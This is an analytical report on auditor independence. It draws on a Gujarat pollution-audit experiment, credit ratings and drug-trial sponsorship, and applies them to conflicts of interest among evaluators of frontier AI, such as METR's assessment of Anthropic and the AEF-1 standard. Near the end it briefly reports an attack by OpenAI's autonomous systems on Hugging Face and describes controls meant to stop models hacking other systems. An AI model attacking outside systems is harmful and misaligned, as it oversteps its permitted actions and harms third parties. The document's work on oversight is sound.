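An auditor who depends on the company can also do only limited harm in an audit under Local Law 144, because most of the work is arithmetic, like the measurements in the Fraunhofer catalogue. None of these studies compared auditors paid by the company with auditors paid by someone else, as an experiment with factories in Gujarat did, so they don't show how often an auditor accepts a convenient choice of data or writes a flattering summary. This would matter more if the city extended the audit to validity or disability, which depend much more on the auditor's judgement.

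## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report more honestly when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. The researchers assigned factories to each kind of audit by lottery, so their results are the best causal evidence in this area, although the experiment changed more than who paid the auditors.

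### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

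The scheme had safeguards much like those for notified bodies and certifiers. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not make the audits reliable. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports could not be trusted. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. They had little reason to fear being struck off, because hardly anyone checked their work.

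### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the result.
- **A fixed fee from a central pool:** the auditor received 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings, from money raised for the study.
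- **Repeat measurements:** engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only:** the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

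Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The percentages for all pollutants are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: repeats | New rules: auditors | New rules: repeats |
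|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it), all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just below the limit, particles in smoke | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a plausible number than to measure a very low one, so some of the inaccuracy may have come from auditors saving money on the work rather than favouring the client. The new rules reduced the clustering below the limit but did not end it.

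Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory assigned by the researchers than at one that had hired it, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. This counts against the strictest view of independence, because the firms still earned fees from other polluters, yet reported much more honestly when the factory they were auditing could neither choose nor pay them and someone might check their work.

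### Cleaner water, but not cleaner air

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the drop in air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules had a large influence on the overall reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

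The J-PAL case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the power after over 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but after fewer than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits are unlikely to change much if nobody acts on them, so there is reason to expect less from better auditors under a law like New York's Local Law 144, which sets no minimum result.

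### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each separately. Their experiment therefore can't show what a central pool would achieve if factories still chose their auditors, or what random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements.

There are some clues about the individual parts. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all these factories at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The bonus also cannot explain the whole effect, because the auditors' readings were already higher than those under the old rules throughout the first year. There is weaker evidence that repeat measurements helped. Auditors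 under the old rules became more accurate when a college had recently checked one of their factories.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per factory, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. Without checks, they would have earned more by keeping the extra money and continuing to invent numbers. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories can choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency attracts business even when the fee is fixed.

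Paying for audits from a common pool was one of four changes in the experiment, so the pool alone may not explain why the audits were more accurate. The money in the pool had been raised for the study. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what AI auditing can learn from other fields, however, summarises the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool of government-distributed money paid for them.

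The regulator later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator's leaders approved three changes in 2012: random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. These took effect in January 2015. 3ie doesn't list the bonus for accuracy among them. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so officials don't choose them either, and that factories pay a fixed cost. The polluters are paying again, but they can't use the money to reward a lenient auditor. An AI scheme could work the same way, with vendors paying a set fee for an assessor they did not choose.

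Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the package's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. J-PAL's case study gives no figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015.

### Bond ratings: bias or better information?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds between 1971 and 1978.

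While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. This pattern looks like the result of a conflict of interest, though the effect is far smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat.

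However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to agencies getting more unpublished information when they have a contract with the issuer. If so, S&P may have raised its ratings because it had learned more about the bonds.

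Evidence from more recent ratings is inconclusive. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. An agency's quality therefore depends on more than who pays it.

### Bias in people who try to be fair

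Conflicts of interest might affect not only auditors who knowingly invent readings but also those who believe they are being objective. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five accounting problems without clear answers. They asked half of the auditors to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the conflict was imaginary and the consent form had mentioned auditor bias. The auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups.

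In a second experiment, with real money at stake, members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Each agent then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

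The way the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates, and those on a fixed fee were biased too. In a third experiment, getting to know their clients made no significant difference either. If this holds for auditors, a fixed fee won't remove the bias of someone who still feels they work for the vendor.

One reason for caution is that each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship. Another is that the agents started out as advisers to one side, whereas an auditor is supposed to be neutral from the beginning. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* also found that bias disappeared when the participants playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to the group's goals. A strong professional culture might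 therefore protect auditors' judgement, as long as the profession values accuracy more than keeping clients.

### Drug studies: good methods, favourable results

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on funding and results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would.

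The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The review found no clear difference in results on harms, although it had only four papers on this.

Manufacturers may fund trials of drugs that are more likely to work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, examined psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial, by 49% according to Drug Discovery News. Oostrom found that publication bias, where unfavourable results are less likely to be published, was important. Registering trials before they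 start may help.

An AI vendor could influence the evidence in the same way without changing any measurements. If it commissions three honest audits and publishes only the best one, its customers will get a false impression. The pymetrics contract prevented the company from suppressing a bad result, but most buyers can't tell whether a vendor has signed such a contract. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit results, available at least in summary. It would work better if vendors had to enter each audit before it began, because then they couldn't quietly leave out the bad ones.

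### What if there is no correct reading?

The Gujarat method could apply most directly to the parts of AI assessment that are measurements. A second team could recalculate the impact ratios in a random fifth of hiring audits, or rerun a triage tool on the same patient records. If the vendor kept the version the first team tested, the comparison could be more exact than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions might have changed between the two visits.

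Many other judgements have no correct reading. One assessor may think 79% accuracy is acceptable for applicants with foreign school certificates, or that nurses have enough time to question a recommendation, and another may disagree. A second assessment then provides only another opinion. Paying assessors for agreement would be risky, because it would reward them for giving the verdict they expected others to give.

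This could make independence more important, because repeat measurements can't deter bias if nobody can show that a verdict was wrong. Ambiguity also makes it easier to reach a convenient conclusion in good faith. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that it takes very little ambiguity to bias people's judgement, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web. They also warned that disclosing a conflict of interest could make an auditor more biased. Gujarat's auditors misreported many readings that anyone with the right equipment could have checked, so it would be surprising if assessors of AI were less tempted where nobody could check. But this is an extrapolation, and none of these studies measured the size of the effect for AI.

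The same difference between pollution and AI can also support the view that competence and access matter more. Gujarat's auditors used standard procedures, so one qualified team could replace another. An assessor drawn by lot to examine a triage tool might know nothing about emergency medicine. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that systems may pass audits too easily because the auditors don't know about a risk or can't test for it rigorously. Even honest inspectors can disagree. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

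Raji and colleagues report that auditors learn more about a company over time, but that supplier inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. The evidence on making auditors rotate is mixed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when understanding a client takes a long time.

Access may be the bigger obstacle. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit or risk being closed, but AI companies can often decide what an assessor sees. Raji and colleagues call lack of access "the most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing. They add that access may matter only if the auditor is also independent. That goes too far, because an auditor paid by the vendor can still find faults for the vendor to fix, as ORCAA did at HireVue. Their claim is more plausible for the published verdict, because readers can't tell what a dependent auditor left out.

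A sensible scheme would choose assessors at random from people qualified to assess that type of system, and give them a legal right to the data they need. Raji and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, in which a regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor or a central fund pays for the work, and a public board oversees auditors. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* also suggests giving early access to auditors whom the developer did not select. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends payment that does not depend on the results, public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and clients, and limits on selling other services to clients. These rules are useful, but an auditor with a fixed fee can still hope that a lenient report will bring the next contract.

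Random assignment also needs enough assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only two or three organisations can test a certain kind of AI system, random assignment will make little difference, because each can expect to be assigned the same developer again soon.

The closest equivalent in the EU AI Act, the outside assessments that the AI Office is responsible for, also lacks repeat measurements. To find out which notified bodies perform badly, the Commission would need testers like the engineering colleges, with the skill and access to repeat some of the tests.

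## AEF-1: a standard of independence for evaluators of frontier AI

Few organisations can properly test the most capable AI models, and some of them have written a standard for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators that the non-profit lab Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

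The Forum had twelve members in November 2026, when Joe Bak-Coleman's paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examined their funding and staff. The members include METR, a Californian non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI; Guidelight, which works on AI standards; and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, so some of the standard's authors work for evaluators that have to meet it. Accountants also write their own ethics code, but this overlap makes outside criticism more useful.

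### What the standard asks

AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (Section 2.2). For other potential conflicts of interest, it requires only that the evaluator clearly disclosed them (Section 2.4), so an evaluator with other ties to the company can still meet the standard.

A checklist turns these conditions into questions, such as whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors. The evaluator answers them itself and publishes the answers with its report. AEF-1 is in that respect a self-assessment of independence, though readers can see the answers, which they often can't with ALTAI.

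The Forum went further in an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and adds these conditions:

| Subject | Condition in the letter |
|---|---|
| Control | Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator |
| Payment | No payment or other reward depends on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with frontier AI companies |
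| Access | The evaluator has the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties |
| Editorial freedom | The evaluator has full editorial control; the company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time |
| Disclosure | The evaluator discloses and reduces conflicts of interest, and is open about its methods, its access and the terms of the work |
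| Retaliation | The company does not punish unflattering findings, and the evaluator can count on funding even if it publishes some |

The rule on payment is weaker than it looks because it allows a company to choose an evaluator and pay it a flat fee, so a lenient evaluator could still hope to be hired again. The last condition, on retaliation and funding, addresses this problem more directly, but the letter doesn't specify where the money should come from.

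### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what such disclosures look like in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

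METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and spent most of them on data analysis for the assessment. Whether tokens count as payment depends on what the evaluator does with them. Tokens used for an assessment are not a fee, just as a car given to a laboratory for crash-testing is not a fee. But METR states on its home page that it also uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) puts the value of such tokens in the millions of dollars. If that is right, losing them would hurt METR's other work.

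*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published after signing a White House accord on outside evaluation, gives the company's own test of independence, which is that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to hold no equity in Anthropic. Whether it depends on Anthropic is harder to judge, because METR could not have done this work without the company's data.

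The largest restriction was on publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but cannot judge that evidence themselves. Anthropic's stated reason fits the exception for intellectual property in the Forum's letter, but a right to redact anything non-public is much broader than the letter allows.

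The terms were worse for an earlier review, in October, of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

METR has also published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's argument about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are evidence that METR does not simply approve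 whatever it is shown, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a finding that could stop a release.

### Recent jobs and pending offers

People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's November post by pointing to AEF-1 as their rules on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examined the standard for gaps. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to the authors' own work.

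The best-supported criticism of AEF-1 is that its checklist covers staff who *simultaneously* work for the company, but not those who left a job there last month, recently consulted for it or have a pending job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- During the November assessment, one METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
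- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and appears among the contributors to its safety documentation for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The first "No" was literally correct. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source for the job talks, so METR seems to have volunteered the information although the checklist didn't ask for it. That speaks well of METR, but a less candid evaluator could have given the same "No" and disclosed nothing more. METR also disclosed Cunningham's move in its 2025 progress report, which said he had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed it. For Hewitt, the evidence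 is his website and OpenAI's list of contributors.

The checklist could easily close this gap by covering any job, contract or offer in the past four years and what the person did in the evaluation. METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, already requires staff to record the details of a conflict and how the people concerned contributed. Staff must then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if all of this were published. Someone negotiating a salary with Anthropic would probably fail that test if they were writing the conclusions, but might pass if they only tidied the data.

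### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but it does not bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic, or Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI. The evaluator would still have to disclose the competitor's equity stake under section 2.4.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Public announcements establish both facts, but as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, they don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example shows that the rule could matter, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

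A competitor's stake also biases an assessor in an unusual direction, by giving it a reason to be harsh. If Anthropic partly owned a firm that assessed OpenAI, a good result would be more believable than usual and a bad one less so. The competitor might also learn the assessed company's secrets. The EU's rules for notified bodies avoid both problems by requiring independence from competitors. American cardiology associations take a middle course when they write treatment guidelines, letting panel members with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

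The AI Evaluator Forum's letter may already have closed part of this gap. It states that "frontier AI companies", in the plural, should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which on a natural reading includes competitors. The Forum could copy that sentence into AEF-1. The sentence would not exclude a firm like Goodfire if Anthropic holds only a minority stake and has no say in how the firm is run.

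### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman illustrates several gaps with an invented evaluator whose sister runs the AI company and whose father invested in it. No specific question in the checklist would reveal either tie. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should cover both, but the evaluator would have to decide that family ties count as potential conflicts.

In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This resolves the concern if nobody had raised the appointment during the investigation. Asking the investigator in advance about pending offers, including offers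 to a spouse, would have settled the matter.

Friendships are more common and harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules. Whether it would have to depends on which METR employees did the work. METR could keep an evaluator with a close friend at Anthropic off the team evaluating Anthropic, but moving everyone out of the shared building would be simpler than tracking who socialises with whom.

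### Dependence on the next invitation

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with a company to keep its access, and disclosing it hardly helps. Almost every evaluator that works inside AI companies has the same incentive, so disclosure doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Contracts can help more than disclosure. Researchers who publish in *PNAS* have usually finished working with a sponsor by the time they declare the relationship, whereas an evaluator may be hoping for years of further access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the arrangements around an evaluator, and recommends written, multi-year terms on access and renewal. It found that the public record of Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents did not show how long the country's access would last or whether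 it would be renewed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company.

A fixed, non-renewable term of, say, three years would give an evaluator long access and still ensure rotation. The company could not end the work early over a bad report, and the evaluator would have no reason to please the company to win an extension. Because companies talk to each other, however, the evaluator might still go easy on one in the hope of work at the next.

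### The donors' shares

Evaluators that refuse company money need other funding, and much of it comes from people who have invested in AI. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators. According to the second post, AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

Gyges traces one such chain, which starts with the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, who are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. For comparison, METR said in late 2025 that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where Coefficient's money would go, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive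 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

It is unclear how much influence passes down a chain this long. Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to those of oil, tobacco and drug companies, and links to Cochrane's review of industry sponsorship. But that review covered studies sponsored directly by manufacturers, so it doesn't show what happens when a charity pays and some of its donors own shares. A donor worried about AI may also want harsh evaluations, even of a company they have invested in.

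Bak-Coleman anticipates the usual defence, that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and can no longer profit personally, but considers it beside the point because the public has to trust the structure. Besides, if a charity's wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, so does the amount it can give to evaluators, whoever formally owns the shares. Evaluators could at least publish what they know about their largest donors' AI holdings.

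A shared fund might weaken the financial tie between evaluators and the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into such a fund. The first contributors would be the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body. The arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat. If the Forum chose the evaluators, the fund would stop any single company from rewarding a lenient report, but would leave the industry as a whole in charge.

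### The charge of effective altruism

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also faulted evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

Staff do move between these organizations. Bak-Coleman, citing Guidelight's own website, noted that Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

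The two charges suggest opposite biases, since closeness to AI companies should make an evaluator too lenient and a conviction that AI may destroy humanity should make it too severe. An evaluator could have both biases, for instance if it exaggerates what models can do but trusts the safety staff of a company where its friends work. METR's November result could have pleased either side, because a company that improves its models twice as fast may both alarm people who fear AI and attract investors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the assessment took place as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

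Beliefs about AI are also a poor basis for excluding assessors. Everyone competent to assess frontier models, including the critics, has some view of how dangerous they are. Bak-Coleman's first post dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". Including people who disagree is more practical than looking for people without opinions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they differ, but evaluators with the same donors and former employers may not differ much.

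### A stricter scheme

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with conflict-of-interest rules similar to those for financial auditors, is stricter than AEF-1 on several of these points. It would require a waiting period both for auditors who come from an AI company and for those who leave to join one. It would standardise the terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, that could revoke accreditation.

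| Tie | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Recent or future job | The checklist asks only about current jobs | Waiting periods in both directions |
| Financial ties | Disclosure, and no control by the assessed company | Mandatory disclosure, and research into other ways of paying auditors |
| Choice of evaluator | No specific safeguard among the clauses in dispute | Standard terms to prevent shopping around |
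| Who checks the evaluator | The evaluator fills in the checklist | An accreditation programme and an oversight body |

Staff from METR and Transluce helped write it, so people at two Forum members have supported stricter rules than the Forum's standard contains. They might gain from a larger market for audits and from accreditation, which can keep out new competitors, but waiting periods would hurt their own careers.

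The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an audit proves. The first level was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their findings.

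These levels mainly measure what an auditor has to take on trust, which AEF-1's questions about conflicts can't show. An evaluator with no ties to the company could still deserve only a low level if it worked from documents the company had selected. METR's November assessment drew on far more internal data than the October review, which relied solely on Anthropic's written report, but Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic provided the data. Better answers about METR's staff and donors would not reveal whether Anthropic had left anything out.

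### Who would be left to do the work?

AI companies and safety officials usually answer complaints about staff ties by saying, as they told Curi, that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. There is some truth in this. Gyges says METR has about 35 employees, but considers it far too small to supervise Anthropic at all.

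The number of people a rule excludes depends on the kind of rule. Suppose 200 people are qualified to assess a frontier company, and 120 of them have worked at one of four such companies in the past four years, 30 at each.

- If nobody with a recent job at any of the companies may take part, 80 people are left.
- If people may not assess their own former employer, 170 are left for each company.
- If people only have to disclose recent jobs, all 200 are left.

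The objection is therefore strong against the first rule and weak against the other two. Most of Bak-Coleman's comparisons with journals concern disclosure, which would cause evaluators some embarrassment but would not make them lose staff. The second rule has its own weakness, because a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares may be unsuited to assess Anthropic. Selling the shares would remove that problem.

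The cardiologists' rule could also work here. Former employees could explain how a company trains its models and where to look for problems, while colleagues without recent ties decided the report's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia, which would make this division easier for small organisations.

Long waiting periods lose more expertise in AI than in accounting. An auditor who spends two years away from a bank still understands banking, but someone who left a frontier company two years ago may never have seen the methods it now uses. A waiting period of six months or a year, combined with four years of full disclosure, would let evaluators bring more current knowledge to their work. It would also have prevented the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from moving there directly after assessing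 it.

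## Outside assessors inside AI companies in 2026

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were part of a wider change in how outsiders examine frontier AI. Evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let them work inside the companies as embedded assessors, and by December some evaluators had agreed on terms.

### The September promises

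Anthropic was the first to pledge to admit independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) traces the promise to alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

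Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions for such work. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides the rules on control, payment and editing described earlier, the forum asked for private conversations with relevant staff and direct contact with the company's board. It also wanted evaluators to examine serious incidents and the company's practices as well as its models. The signatories included staff of METR and Transluce, so the letter partly set out the terms wanted by organisations that would soon be negotiating.

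OpenAI published its own list on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but the report should still describe the fault as the assessor found it, so that readers know what was wrong.

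### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed on deadlines for these layers and that the White House published the deadlines on 3 December.

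| Layer | What the company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Ways to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to stop it from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal check | A team that tests whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | 31 December 2026 |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
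| Board | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of the above | First review meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Three of the four layers are self-assessment, since the people involved are part of the company. The fourth is an external check, but it would involve much less than Altman promised. An auditor could assess the effectiveness of a company's controls without working in its offices or having an employee's access to its systems.

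The accord also does not define independence, set qualifications for assessors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. The gap is still real, since under the accord a company could apparently hire a firm in which it owns shares and call that firm independent.

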